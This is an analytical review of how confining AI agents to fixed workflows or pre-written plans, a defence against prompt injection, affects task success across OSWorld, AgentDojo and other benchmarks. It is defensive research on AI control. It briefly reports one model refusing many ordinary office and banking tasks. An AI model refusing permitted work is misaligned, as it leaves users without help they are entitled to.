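A log contains only what people or machines entered, which sometimes isn't what happened. Fasolino's data shows all 1,754 patients reaching triage exactly one second after entering the department, presumably because the software recorded both events together.

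*Workflow From Within and Without*, a 1995 field study by Bowers, Button and Sharrock, provides a more serious example. The researchers observed a British printing firm that ran three print shops inside a government department. The contract required a workflow system, which they call PRINTFLOW PF2. Operators had to log each process at a keypad, though the system did not control the machines. The system assumed that the office registered every job before work began, that one operator carried out each process, and that an operator did one process at a time.

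The printers started regular jobs before the order came in. While a machine ran off thousands of copies, its operator scanned the next few jobs. Colleagues covered for one another at lunch and shared out large jobs when someone was overloaded. These habits kept the work moving, but the system had no proper way to record them, so an operator who took over a machine at lunch had to log the work under the absent colleague's name.

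The London shop kept using the keypads and worked overtime every week for nearly a year. Its staff cleared their in-trays during the working day only once in six months, after the system had been down for three days. Staff at the two northern shops gave up on the keypads and made notes on paper, which one administrator typed in at the end of the day or the next morning. An event log from the northern shops would probably show jobs passing from one process to the next with near-perfect fitness, because the system accepted entries only in that form.

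The department wanted to see what it was paying for, and PF2 could report the time and materials spent on each job. Bowers and colleagues accept that such a system might be reasonable if the firm includes the cost of the extra work in its bid for the contract.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman had supplied the theory behind such studies. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that people draw on plans as a resource while they act, but that plans don't determine what they do. Canoeists may plan a route through rapids from the bank, but once on the water they respond to the current. *Colour, it's just a constant problem*, a study of colour printing, summarises the criticism of workflow systems that followed: designers often start from an idealised picture of the work, and the people who do it then translate their actions to suit the system, work around it or ignore it.

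The print shops are in one respect a milder case than confined agents. PF2 only recorded the work, so the printers could work in their own way and correct the record later. An agent that software holds to the same process model can't start a job early or hand half of it to a colleague, so the same mistakes in the model would do more harm.

### Exceptions in a routine process

Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, studied how a large electronics manufacturer prepared orders for its factories. Software was supposed to process about 100,000 orders a year with little help, but the firm employed 100 people to check and correct the software's output. Exceptions fell into eight major types, and every order needed some manual work.

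The 100% figure reflects a missing function more than irregular orders. The software scheduled each order only to the month, so a person always had to choose the week. The software also assigned components to the wrong factory in a quarter to a half of all orders, which is a better sign of trouble. Its rules were correct when the firm installed it, but the firm had since opened and merged factories. After all the checking, about 8% of orders still contained a mistake, which the factory or the customer discovered.

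This process looked routine and had changed little in a decade, but a graph drawn from the official procedure would have left out much of what the order processors did. For example, they kept an undocumented list of important customers. Experienced staff handled one and a half times as many orders as novices, who had to ask around for this kind of information.

### Error, evasion and good reasons

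Defenders of fixed workflows can reply that many deviations shouldn't happen. Clerks forget steps, skip checks and do favours, and a workflow that prevents this improves the work. Van der Aalst lists rework, procrastination, data entry problems and miscommunication among the causes of variability, along with human flexibility and ingenuity. He also warns against judging deviations by their frequency, since undesirable behaviour may be common and rare behaviour may be exactly right.

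The reply matters for estimating coverage, because a case that left the graph might have succeeded on a permitted path. Let d be the share of recorded cases that left the graph, and e the share of those that a permitted path would have served just as well. If the cases that stayed on the graph succeeded, then:

coverage = 1 − d(1 − e)

If 30% of cases left the graph and half of those were mistakes, coverage is 85%, not 70%. A log gives d, the share of cases that left the graph. Finding e, the share of those that were mistakes, requires examining individual cases to learn why they deviated.

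Strong and Miller did this by type of exception, and their findings only partly support the reply. Some exceptions were errors, such as the outdated factory assignments or a salesperson ordering components that didn't fit together. Better software could prevent many of these, and the firm was working on it.

Other exceptions arose because departments wanted different things. Official policy was to require complete orders, serve customers in order of arrival and prohibit changes in the last 30 days before delivery. Salespeople submitted incomplete orders anyway to meet their targets. Factories with no backlog readily started work without a delivery address, which they didn't need until the product was ready. Customers who couldn't change an order could refuse to accept it.

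The firm built these policies into its software, but the exceptions continued and became more expensive. For instance, staff had to resubmit some revised orders as if they were new. Strong and Miller predicted that if manufacturing refused all incomplete orders, it would receive orders with inaccurate details that someone would change later. An AI agent inside the graph would face the same problem, because a salesperson could still enter a false address that passes the check the graph requires.

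Fasolino is more optimistic about standardising the emergency department, and proposes four care pathways to reduce the 884 variants to fewer than 50. Urgent patients stayed 8.0 hours on average and higher-priority critical patients stayed 5.8, which suggests that better coordination could help. But the log has no staffing data and doesn't show whether the urgent patients were waiting for nurses, test results or a bed. Nobody has yet tested whether the pathways would reduce the variants that far, and some of the variation may be what the patients needed.

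### How much organisations automate

In the mid-1990s, the workflow industry adopted the term *straight-through processing* for handling a case without manual intervention. Many projects failed to achieve it. A cheaper approach is *robotic process automation* (RPA), in which software robots click and type in existing programs as a person would. Van der Aalst writes in *Process Mining and RPA* that conventional automation is cost-effective only for the most frequent variants of a process. RPA extends automation to moderately frequent routine work, and people still handle the rare variants. The robots suit repetitive work with few exceptions and little need for judgment, and even a changed screen layout can disrupt them.

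Van der Aalst also offers a rule of thumb, without measurements, that 80% of cases are simple and the other 20% take up 80% of an organisation's resources. If that is roughly right, a graph that handled every simple case perfectly would have 80% coverage but save at most a fifth of the resources. An office that wants an agent to free up staff should therefore weight cases by effort when it measures coverage.

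Strong and Miller give measured rates, though only for single steps in one firm. An expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) worked out how components fitted together and was right for 98% of orders. It handed the other orders to technicians, reported why it had failed, and helped them finish the job. The firm normally required a system to handle at least 95% of its cases before going into service. A system that assigned factories for midrange products reached 98%. One for large products went into service at 80% because large orders were few and complicated, and the remaining cases weren't worth programming. Management was unhappy with this.

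Even when each step in a process handles most orders automatically, many orders can still need manual work. If an order passes through eight steps that each handle 98% of orders, and failures are independent, 85% of orders get through without help. At 95% per step, only 66% do.

Language models could raise these rates without changing the graph. A rule-based program may fail on a letter that gives the delivery address in an unusual place, while a model can read the letter and fill in the field. Some of the 1995 exceptions would therefore be ordinary cases for an agent today. But reading better doesn't help when the graph lacks a step that the case needs, such as a way to start production before the customer has settled the details.

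## Writing every branch before the agent sees its surroundings

A single-shot plan avoids fitting one graph to every case. But the model has to write it before seeing the customer's file, the database or the screen, so the plan is only as good as the model's guesses about what they contain.

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) expresses the difference in symbols. Let q be the request, a_t the action at step t, o_t what the agent observes after that action, and π the model:

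free agent: a_t ~ π(q, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

plan written in advance: P ~ π(q)

The sign ~ means the model draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on the items in brackets. A free agent can base each action on everything it has seen so far, whereas the plan P depends only on the request. If P has branches, observations determine which ones the run follows, but they can't add new branches.

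The longer a run is, the more likely it is to meet something the plan doesn't cover. Suppose, using an invented figure, that the plan has a suitable branch at each step with probability 0.98, independently of the other steps. A run of n steps then stays within the plan with probability 0.98^n, which is 0.90 for 5 steps, 0.67 for 20 and 0.44 for 41. To reach 0.90 over 41 steps, the planner would have to anticipate 99.7% of the outcomes at each step. Real surprises tend to come together (if the wrong program is open at the start, many later steps go wrong), so somewhat more runs would stay within the plan than the formula suggests.

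### A planner that never sees the screen

Planning ahead is hard for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent normally looks at a screenshot, clicks or types something, and looks again. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program written in advance could replace this loop, with the aim of keeping the agent from taking new instructions from text on a web page. It used OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in a web browser, office programs and other desktop software, where scripts check whether the agent reached the right result.

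Their system divides the work between two models. The planner, GPT-5 in the main experiments, never sees the screen. It receives the request and a list of functions, then writes a program in a language like Python. A perception model looks at the screen whenever the program calls it and returns a value, such as a short description or the coordinates of a button, but it can't change the program. The team tried three perception models: UI-TARS-1.5-7B and OpenCUA-32B, which are fairly small and free to download, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

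The planner's instructions tell it to build the program from a repeated pattern of three steps:

- *Observe.* The program asks for a description of the screen or a list of the elements on the page.
- *Verify.* A function compares the description with a guess, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the answer selects a branch.
- *Act.* The program clicks or types, then checks whether the screen changed.

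One OSWorld task reads, in full, "Browse the natural products database." The request doesn't mention that the browser is already open at drugs.com. GPT-5's program therefore begins by checking whether the screen shows a website, the desktop or an empty search page, with a fallback if it shows none of these. If there is a cookie banner, the program looks for the consent button using four descriptions, each with two search methods. If a website is open, it tries the site's search box and searches the wider web only if the results look irrelevant.

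The right page is several clicks away, under a list of drugs by category. Foerster and colleagues found that planners were too quick to leave a website and search elsewhere, so they added instructions advising against it. They also point out that a person might need several attempts to find the page. A free agent can read each menu before choosing a link, but the planner has to guess what the menus contain.

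### How large the plans become

For comparison, Foerster and colleagues measured plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Its agents use typed tools, which have named inputs and results of a known form. A tool for sending email, for instance, takes a recipient, a subject and a body. A click, by contrast, could open a menu or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

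| Average per plan | Typed tools | Computer use, general instructions | Computer use, observe-verify-act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Share of branches that depend only on the plan's own values | 79% | 7% | 9% |

Most branches in the typed-tool plans depend on values the planner controls, such as loop counters. In the computer-use plans, over 90% of branches depend on information the program obtains during the run.

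Roughly half the calls in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that a given run never reaches, so a typical run makes about 20 of the 41 calls. In the illustration above, that would make 0.67 a better estimate than 0.44. The extra branches also make it more likely that the plan covers what the agent encounters at each step. A long plan may therefore do better than a short one for the same task, even though tasks that need more steps are harder to plan.

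Foerster and colleagues see an advantage in letting a user inspect and approve the plan before it runs. This is realistic for a plan with five tool calls. Few people would read 213 lines with 40 branches to approve the plan for a one-sentence request, so software would do most of the checking for plans of that size.

### What the 57% figure counts

According to the paper's summary, the method retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. The baseline is an unconfined Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 109 of the 339 tasks that the scripts can properly check, with one attempt at each task and at most 15 steps. The confined system, with GPT-5 planning and Claude looking at the screen, solved 62 of those 109 tasks (57%) with up to five attempts at each, and 31 (28%) with one attempt.

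OSWorld has a script that can pick out the successful attempt from five, but a person's own computer usually doesn't. A failed attempt there may also leave files half-edited. Foerster and colleagues describe the multi-attempt figure as an upper bound and the single-attempt figure as a conservative estimate.

The 28% understates retained utility because it covers only tasks the free agent had already solved. A second run of the free agent would probably fail some of them too, and the confined system gets no credit for solving tasks the free agent had failed. On the other hand, the 15-step limit held Claude back. It scored 37.7% overall, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps.

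The UI-TARS results show roughly how much the choice of tasks affects retained utility, because the team also ran the confined version on the whole benchmark. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved alone, one confined attempt solved 25, a retained utility of 0.42. On all 339 tasks, one confined attempt solved 51, compared with 60 for UI-TARS alone, a retained utility of 0.85. The team did not run the confined version of Claude on the whole benchmark, so its retained utility on all the tasks is unknown.

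The paper's other headline result, an improvement of up to 19% for small models, compares three attempts per task with one. UI-TARS alone scored 24.4% with one attempt, and the confined system scored 29.0% with three, which is 19% higher. (Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default.) With one attempt each, the confined system solves nine fewer tasks than UI-TARS alone, even though GPT-5, a far stronger model, writes its plans.

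### Instructions, planners and cost

The planner's instructions made a large difference to how many tasks the confined system solved. Foerster and colleagues compared the observe-verify-act instructions with a general prompt that lacked both the pattern and the verifying function. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved, with three attempts each, the confined system solved 11 with the general prompt and 35 with the observe-verify-act instructions, a gain of 40 percentage points. With one attempt each, it solved 4 with the general prompt and 25 with the observe-verify-act instructions.

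With the general prompt, the planner often left out checks and fallbacks, so one early error ruined every later step. The better instructions describe routines that many tasks share, such as closing a cookie banner, finding out whether a browser is open or recovering from a failed click, so that the plan treats common surprises as what workflow designers call expected exceptions. But the team developed these instructions by studying plans that had succeeded on OSWorld, so part of the gain may not carry over to other work.

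The choice of perception model hardly mattered. With five attempts at each of the same 60 tasks, the system solved 39 with UI-TARS, 40 with OpenCUA and 41 with Claude. The choice of planner mattered much more. Of nine planners tested on 17 tasks, again with five attempts, GPT-5 solved 12, Grok-4 solved 10, and the others solved between four and six each. Weaker planners left out fallbacks or had no robust strategy for complicated programs.

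GPT-5 ranks first partly because its plans varied more from one attempt to the next. On the first attempt, it solved only three of the 17 tasks, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved five. Gemini 3 Pro then kept writing much the same plan and solved only one more task in four further attempts. This small test doesn't show that GPT-5 is the best planner for a user who gets one attempt.

Planning ahead required relatively few extra tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In a test on 17 tasks, the confined system used 1.88 times as many tokens as UI-TARS alone, compared with 29.6 times for a related design whose planner acts step by step under information-flow rules. Input rose from about 1.8 million tokens to just under 3 million. Output rose from about 13,000 to 456,000, mostly because the planner writes long programs. The charges came to $5.40, or about 32 cents per task,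 with up to five attempts at each.

### Later tests on computer use

A fairer comparison gives both agents the same model and the same number of attempts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster et al., 2026) compares them this way on 361 tasks, with up to five attempts per task. The tasks come from a version of OSWorld in which agents can also call some programs' functions directly. The confined system also limited which websites and tools each branch could use, so the results include any performance lost to those limits.

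| Free agent | Confined system | Tasks solved, free | Tasks solved, confined | Retained utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-5 | Sonnet-5 in both roles | 184 | 140 | 0.76 |
| kimi-k2.5 | kimi-k2.5 in both roles | 152 | 92 | 0.61 |
| OpenCUA-32B | GPT-5 plans, OpenCUA-32B looks | 111 | 120 | 1.08 |
| OpenCUA-7B | GPT-5 plans, OpenCUA-7B looks | 86 | 117 | 1.36 |
| UI-TARS | GPT-5 plans, UI-TARS looks | 85 | 133 | 1.56 |

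Only the first two rows isolate the effect of confinement. In the others, GPT-5 helps the confined system but not the free agent, so a ratio above 1 shows the value of a stronger model. The advantage is much smaller for OpenCUA-32B than for the two 7B models. Zingrillo and colleagues suggest that planning before seeing the screen helps less, and may interfere, as the model that looks at the screen becomes more capable.

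The loss for Sonnet-5 was uneven across types of task. Confinement cut its successes on spreadsheet tasks from 35 to 14 out of 47, and on tasks that involve several programs from 34 to 16 out of 93. Both kinds of work probably depend heavily on contents that the planner can't see. But the confined system solved more tasks than the free agent in the image editor GIMP (16 against 9 out of 26) and in the code editor VS Code (18 against 14 out of 23).

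Combining several plans before execution reduces the need for repeated attempts. Zingrillo and colleagues had GPT-5 write five plans for each task, each with a different emphasis, such as using menus or checking feasibility first. A final call merged them into one branching program. With UI-TARS looking at the screen, this raised first-attempt successes from 78 to 105 of the 361 tasks. Five separate attempts solved 133. The merged plan cost $0.59 per task, against $0.33 for ordinary planning with retries, but nobody has to pick out the successful attempt.

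Planning without seeing the environment also takes more skill than reacting to it. In a small trial with 20 tasks, OpenCUA-32B solved six when it could act freely but only one when it also had to write the plan. Many of its programs failed to run, and their median length was two statements, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's.

### Typed tools and websites

Typed tools should suit planning better, because the planner knows what each tool does and what kind of result it returns. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested this with teams of agents, in which a coordinating agent passes parts of a task to specialists. One of their benchmarks, AssetOpsBench, covers industrial equipment maintenance. They excluded 29 tasks that were impossible because the data was missing, leaving 112.

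They tried two degrees of confinement. In the looser one, every agent writes its program in advance, but the coordinator can include data it has collected in its request to a specialist, which then sees that data when it plans. In the stricter one, no planner sees collected data, so it is closer to a true single-shot plan for the whole team.

| Model | Free | Looser confinement | Stricter confinement |
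|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Under the stricter arrangement, retained utility is 0.91 for GPT-5.5 but 0.42 for Flash-Lite, the weakest model. The loss tends to shrink as models improve, though not consistently. Without confinement, Fable 5 did as well as GPT-5.5, but confinement lowered its utility by about 20 points and GPT-5.5's by only 8.

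On 97 office, banking and travel tasks adapted from AgentDojo, the older models lost far more than Fable 5 did. GPT-4.1's score fell from 78.4% to 38.1% under the looser confinement and to 24.7% under the stricter one. GPT-5.5's fell from 86.6% to 73.2% and then to 66.0%. Fable 5 refused many of these tasks even when unconfined, but on the 45 it didn't refuse, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% under both levels of confinement. Its large loss on the maintenance tasks therefore doesn't reflect a general inability to plan ahead.

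Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that another action was needed, but the program had no branch for it. In other cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The coordinator's program was already written, so it used the data as if it were correct. The planners also needed a description of every tool's output format, because they had to write code to read results they had never seen. Free agents could manage without these descriptions because they saw the results.

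On websites, planning ahead has outperformed choosing each action along the way, though it relied on a carefully prepared interface. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built typed operations by hand for four sites, including a shop and a forum. A model writes a Python program that uses these operations and tests it against simulated responses, and then a separate engine runs it on the live site. Averaged over three models, the system solved 77.8% of 581 tasks. An agent that chose its actions as it went solved 66.7% with the same operations and a browser, and 55.1% with only a browser.

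The first two figures give a retained utility of 1.17, but this overstates how well a strict single-shot plan would do. If the program fails, the model receives an error message and can rewrite it, up to three times. The error message is an observation that changes the plan, though it contains nothing written by the site's users. The system also tests its code before use, while the free agent was a simple loop limited to 30 steps. The system took longer too, averaging 327 seconds per task against the free agent's 87.

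The interface may matter more than the kind of website. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) recommends full plans for uniform sites with rigid rules, such as business software and standard online shops, and step-by-step planning for changeable sites, such as GitLab, which is used to manage software projects. Yet programs written by Chow and colleagues' system solved about 93% of the GitLab tasks, because the model could call operations with known effects instead of having to predict pages.

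*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps. With a function that returns every matching product, the program doesn't need branches for page layouts, pop-ups or the number of result pages. Its length depends on the logic of the task, not on how many different screens might appear. This is consistent with the gap between 4.9 and 41.1 tool calls. But someone has to build the functions, and one forum's own programming interface supports only a third of the tasks that the benchmark sets there.

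### When the steps are in the data

Foerster and colleagues expect single-shot planning to become more useful as reasoning models improve, and argue that many tasks depend less on live observation than they seem to. A planner can predict a program's menus if it knows the program well, and can allow for several starting states if it has good instructions. The rise from 11 to 35 solved tasks and GPT-5.5's small loss on the maintenance tasks both support this.

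But retained utility rises only if the confined agent improves faster than the free one, and a better model helps both. In the OSWorld tests by Zingrillo and colleagues, Sonnet-5 solved 140 tasks when it both planned and read the screen. The older GPT-5 solved almost as many, 133, with the small UI-TARS reading the screen. A free Sonnet-5 solved 184. Zingrillo and colleagues take the lower results of their same-model systems as a sign that interface states are hard to anticipate. They propose training planners on records of computer use, which might teach them common routines and failures.

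Training can't help a planner when the request leaves the choice of steps to a text it hasn't read. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find an email from the boss and "do whatever it says to do". The email might ask for a meeting, a refund or a new spreadsheet. Foerster and colleagues also accept this as a fundamental limit of keeping the planner away from the data.

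In the complaints office, a good planner can foresee that a customer might report a missing parcel in the questionnaire, so it can write a branch in advance that queries the warehouse. It can do this without knowing whether this customer's parcel is missing, which only the returned questionnaire will show. But if the manager's note in the file reads "follow the steps agreed with the customer last week", the planner can't write those steps in advance, because they exist only in last week's letter.

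If a share u of tasks can't be planned in advance, a single-shot plan without handover can succeed on at most 1 − u of all tasks. Suppose u is 10%, the free agent does equally well on both kinds of task, and the confined agent matches it on tasks that can be planned. Retained utility is then 0.9, and a better planner can't raise it.

Nobody has good figures for u in ordinary work. Piet and colleagues sorted the 860 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, by hand. They judged that a fixed program could complete 81% without any model at run time, and that the other 19% also needed a model to interpret text, such as deciding whether a review is negative. No task needed a new plan during the run. They assumed complete typed interfaces for every site and didn't run an agent, so this measures what is possible in principle. Benchmark designers also have reason to avoid open-ended instructions,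 because a script has to check the results, so an office that handles correspondence could have a much higher u.

A planner can partly get around this limit by writing a branch for each kind of request it expects. For the boss's email, the program could have branches for arranging a meeting, sending a document and paying an invoice. A model would classify the request, and anything that fit no branch would go to a person. This works if requests are of a few known kinds, though a misleading observation can still cause the model to pick the wrong permitted branch. If the email contains several requests, the program can loop through them and choose a branch for each.

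Adding actions to the menu also weakens the confinement. A plan that loops over three harmless actions still rules out nearly everything the agent might otherwise do. But if the loop covers every available tool and a model fills in the details from the email, the program permits any sequence of actions even though its text is fixed, much like the Petri net with a single central place.

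## Fixed order against free movement on the same tasks

A single-shot plan fixes every action in advance, while a looser plan fixes only the subtasks and their order, so the model can choose its actions within each subtask. In the complaints office, an agent following the looser plan could evaluate a complaint in any way it chose, but it couldn't return to the evaluation after starting the reply. Gharzeddine and Saab (2026), in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how this restriction affects performance by running four controllers on the same tasks, each with a different degree of freedom to move between subtasks.

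### Four controllers

The simplest controller is ReAct (from "reason" and "act"), a common type of free agent in which a single model handles the whole task.

The other three split the work between LLM calls with different roles. A planner divides the task into subtasks, and an executor works on one subtask at a time. Between subtasks, an analyser reviews what happened, updates a record of progress and passes advice to the next executor. These controllers differ mainly in where the run may go next:

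- *DepDAG.* The planner writes a new graph for each task. After each subtask, the run can move forward, stop or repeat the same subtask (a local retry), but it can't return to an earlier one.
- *Task-specific connected graph.* The planner again writes new subtasks for each task, but any subtask can follow any other. Each transition has a condition in ordinary language, and the analyser chooses among them.
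- *Generic connected graph.* This allows the same free movement, but the planner writes the subtasks once for the whole benchmark.

All three graphs exist before the run starts, but only DepDAG's rules out some moves between subtasks. None of the 7,280 transitions in its logs went back to an earlier subtask. Of these, 3,511 repeated the same subtask, 2,722 moved forward, and the other 1,047 ended the run.

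The tasks come from three benchmarks. In TextCraft, a text game, the agent makes an item from ingredients, some of which it must craft first. Deeper tasks require more intermediate items. ALFWorld is a simulated household with tasks such as putting a clean egg in the microwave, and the agent has to find the egg. In Finance-Agent, the agent answers questions about companies by searching official filings and the web.

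| Benchmark | Test tasks | Tool calls allowed per run | Tool calls allowed per visit to a subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, depth 2 | 203 | 30 | 5 |
| TextCraft, depth 3 | 82 | 50 | 5 |
| TextCraft, depth 4 | 11 | 100 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 134 | 75 | 15 |
| Finance-Agent | 35 | 20 | 20 |

The ReAct agent has only the overall limit. In the main comparison, every role used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and each controller ran with three random seeds.

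### Success rates and cost

| Benchmark | ReAct | DepDAG | Task-specific connected graph | Generic connected graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, depth 3 | 82.5% | 61.0% | 50.4% | 71.5% |
| ALFWorld | 33.8% | 44.3% | 58.2% | 56.7% |
| Finance-Agent | 12.4% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 15.2% |

DepDAG's retained utility relative to ReAct is 0.74 on TextCraft at depth 3, 1.31 on ALFWorld and 0.85 on Finance-Agent. ReAct also beat both connected graphs at the other TextCraft depths, though only narrowly at depth 2, where it solved 94.3% of tasks and the generic graph solved 93.9%.

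The connected graphs needed more tool calls than ReAct. In successful runs at depth 3, ReAct averaged 16.0 calls and the generic graph 22.1. On ALFWorld, ReAct averaged 12.9 and the connected graphs about 29 to 30, partly because the graphs also solved tasks on which ReAct failed. But even on the ALFWorld tasks both could solve, the generic graph used about 173,000 tokens per task, almost four times as many as ReAct.

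ReAct is allowed to take any action that DepDAG can, so a lack of freedom can't explain its low score on ALFWorld. DepDAG also has a planner, separate goals for each subtask and a record of progress, which probably help a weak model. The retained utility of 1.31 therefore includes the benefits of planning and memory as well as any effect of confinement.

### What retrying and returning are worth

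The closest match for DepDAG is the task-specific connected graph, since both use a planner, executors and an analyser, and both get new subtasks for each task. Gharzeddine and Saab also tested DepDAG without local retry. (An earlier version of their paper gives these no-retry results under the name DepDAG.) This makes it possible to compare three degrees of freedom:

| Permitted moves between subtasks | TextCraft, depth 3 | ALFWorld | Finance-Agent |
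|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 17.9% | 52.2% | 9.5% |
| Forward, or repeat the current subtask | 61.0% | 44.3% | 10.5% |
| Any | 50.4% | 58.2% | 14.3% |

On TextCraft, local retry more than tripled the success rate, but free movement then lowered it by about 11 points. On ALFWorld, local retry lowered the success rate by 8 points, and free movement gave the best result.

The limits on tool calls probably explain much of the effect of retry. A TextCraft subtask gets only five calls per visit. The task-specific connected graphs have about five subtasks, so a forward-only version would have to stop after about 25 calls, half of what the run allows. Repeating a subtask gives the executor more calls to finish it, and part of the apparent benefit of local retry comes from those extra calls. On ALFWorld, five subtasks with 15 calls each already reach the run's limit of 75, so a retry takes calls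 away from later subtasks.

On ALFWorld, returning to earlier subtasks raised the success rate by 14 points over DepDAG with retry, but by only 6 points over DepDAG without retry. The connected graph's success rate had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across the three seeds, so the 6-point gain is uncertain.

### Known recipes, hidden objects and poor evidence

Gharzeddine and Saab attribute the pattern to the structure of the tasks. In TextCraft, the recipes determine which items the agent has to make first. Once it knows the recipes, it can work straight through them, and extra routing mostly gives it chances to get off track. In one failed run with the generic graph, the agent had to make polished granite, which requires granite, which in turn requires diorite. It made diorite but never granite, and kept trying to craft the final item while moving between two subtasks about raw materials.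 Going back didn't help because it had never taken the missing step. The run used 50 calls.

In ALFWorld, the agent can't see where things are, and an early mistake may not show until later. In a task to put a pencil on a shelf, the agent found the pencil on a desk but kept putting it back there. During the next subtask, placing the pencil, it was distracted by a keychain. The analyser detected this and sent it back to the subtask of locating the pencil, and the run succeeded after 34 calls. DepDAG doesn't allow a return to an earlier subtask, although its executor has every tool and might have searched for the pencil again on its own.

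Free movement can also go wrong on ALFWorld. An agent looking for a clean egg found a cold one and spent all 75 calls taking it, placing it and washing it without finishing the task. The planner had named the first subtask "locate clean egg", which may have led the analyser to treat the egg as clean before the agent had washed it.

On Finance-Agent, the differences are too small to rank the controllers. Each attempted 35 questions three times, so 10.5% is 11 correct answers out of 105 and 15.2% is 16. In separate runs, also with gpt-4o-mini in every role, successful runs of the connected graphs never revisited a subtask, so the freedom to return to one is unlikely to explain the few extra correct answers.

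Gharzeddine and Saab attribute the low scores to difficulty finding, interpreting and combining evidence, which routing can't fix. A check with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is consistent with this. ReAct answered 16 of 70 questions correctly and the generic graph 12, even though the graph made nearly twice as many tool calls. An automatic classification of ReAct's 54 failures attributed 20 to missing or misread sources and five to repeating steps without progress. It left half unexplained, so the evidence for this account is only moderate.

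### When the route hardly matters

To test how well runs recover from bad routing, Gharzeddine and Saab gave each tool call a 50% chance of being followed by a jump to a random subtask. At TextCraft depth 3, the task-specific graph's success rate fell from 57.3% to 19.5%, while the generic graph's fell only from 69.5% to 65.4%. The starting figures differ slightly from those above because the planner also saw summaries of earlier successes in these runs. On ALFWorld, the task-specific graph lost about 13% of its successes and the generic graph lost 23%.

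The generic graph's resilience on TextCraft suggests that routing contributed little to its success there. The graph's subtasks are broad and every executor has all the tools, so an executor in the wrong subtask can often continue the task anyway.

Restricting the tools in each subtask lowered success rates far more than fixing the order did. At depth 3, it cut the generic graph's success rate from 69.5% to 38.6% and the task-specific graph's from 57.3% to 17.1%, even though the agent could still move anywhere in both. With all tools available, DepDAG's success rate was only 10.5 points below the generic graph's. A workflow designed for security usually restricts both order and tools, so DepDAG's results probably understate how much such a workflow would lower the success rate of a model this weak.

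### Would better models or better graphs change the result?

Gharzeddine and Saab chose a weak model because stronger agents come close to solving some of these benchmarks, which leaves little difference to measure. But a weak model also makes poor use of free movement. When they replaced only the analyser with gpt-5-mini, a newer small model, the generic graph's success at depth 3 rose from 69.5% to 91.1%. With gpt-5-mini as both executor and analyser, the graph solved every TextCraft task and 91.5% of those in ALFWorld. They ran DepDAG only with gpt-4o-mini, so they did not measure how much a forward-only order lowers a stronger model's success on these tasks.

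The quality of the graph matters about as much as the moves it permits. On ALFWorld, showing the planner summaries of earlier successes raised the task-specific graph's success rate from 58.2% to 71.9%, a 14-point gain as large as the graph's lead over DepDAG. An expert who knew the tasks could presumably write a better forward-only graph than gpt-4o-mini did.

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, wrote fixed workflows by hand for 19 tasks, including logic puzzles, medical calculations, scheduling and tax returns. They compared these with a ReAct agent that used the same tools and model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The workflows averaged 0.64 and ReAct 0.56, a retained utility of 1.14, and the workflows cost less than half as much. They did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, with their largest lead on questions about financial tables (0.75 against 0.32). ReAct's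 largest lead was 0.09.

Single-shot plans by the same model averaged 0.49. The 15-point gap between the two kinds of fixed plan shows how much it matters who writes the plan, but it also reflects the roughly six weeks the researchers spent building and tuning their systems on practice data. The ReAct agent had a default prompt, and its tool calls often failed because of simple errors, so a better-tuned free agent might have scored higher.

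A model can also write good workflows if it can test them. Kumar and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro draft workflows and revise them over several rounds based on their failures. On three kinds of logic puzzle, its workflows averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the human-written ones. Gemini's scores are from its best round, which inflates them somewhat. Still, lack of practice seems to limit a planner more than being a model does.

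*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) forces agents to follow one planning pattern at a time. For one model, Gemma-4-26B, a predefined plan was the best single pattern on the web benchmark Mind2Web.

### Returning to an earlier state with a stronger model

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps an agent to return to an earlier step, using GPT-5.4, a far stronger model than gpt-4o-mini. Their system saves the agent's files and working context at every step. If the agent gets stuck, it can pick an earlier point, restore both, and continue with a note about what went wrong. The baseline agent can take any action but can't rewind, so it has to repair mistakes from its current state.

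On 82 long engineering tasks, rewinding raised success from 62.2% to 87.8%. Every task can be solved without going back, as a script of about 79 lines demonstrates, so a forward-only graph could in principle cover them all. But the agent has to discover the right order as it works, and some wrong steps destroy things it will need later. In one task, it has to remove leaked passwords from a code repository and recover colleagues' lost work. Removing the passwords first permanently deletes that work.

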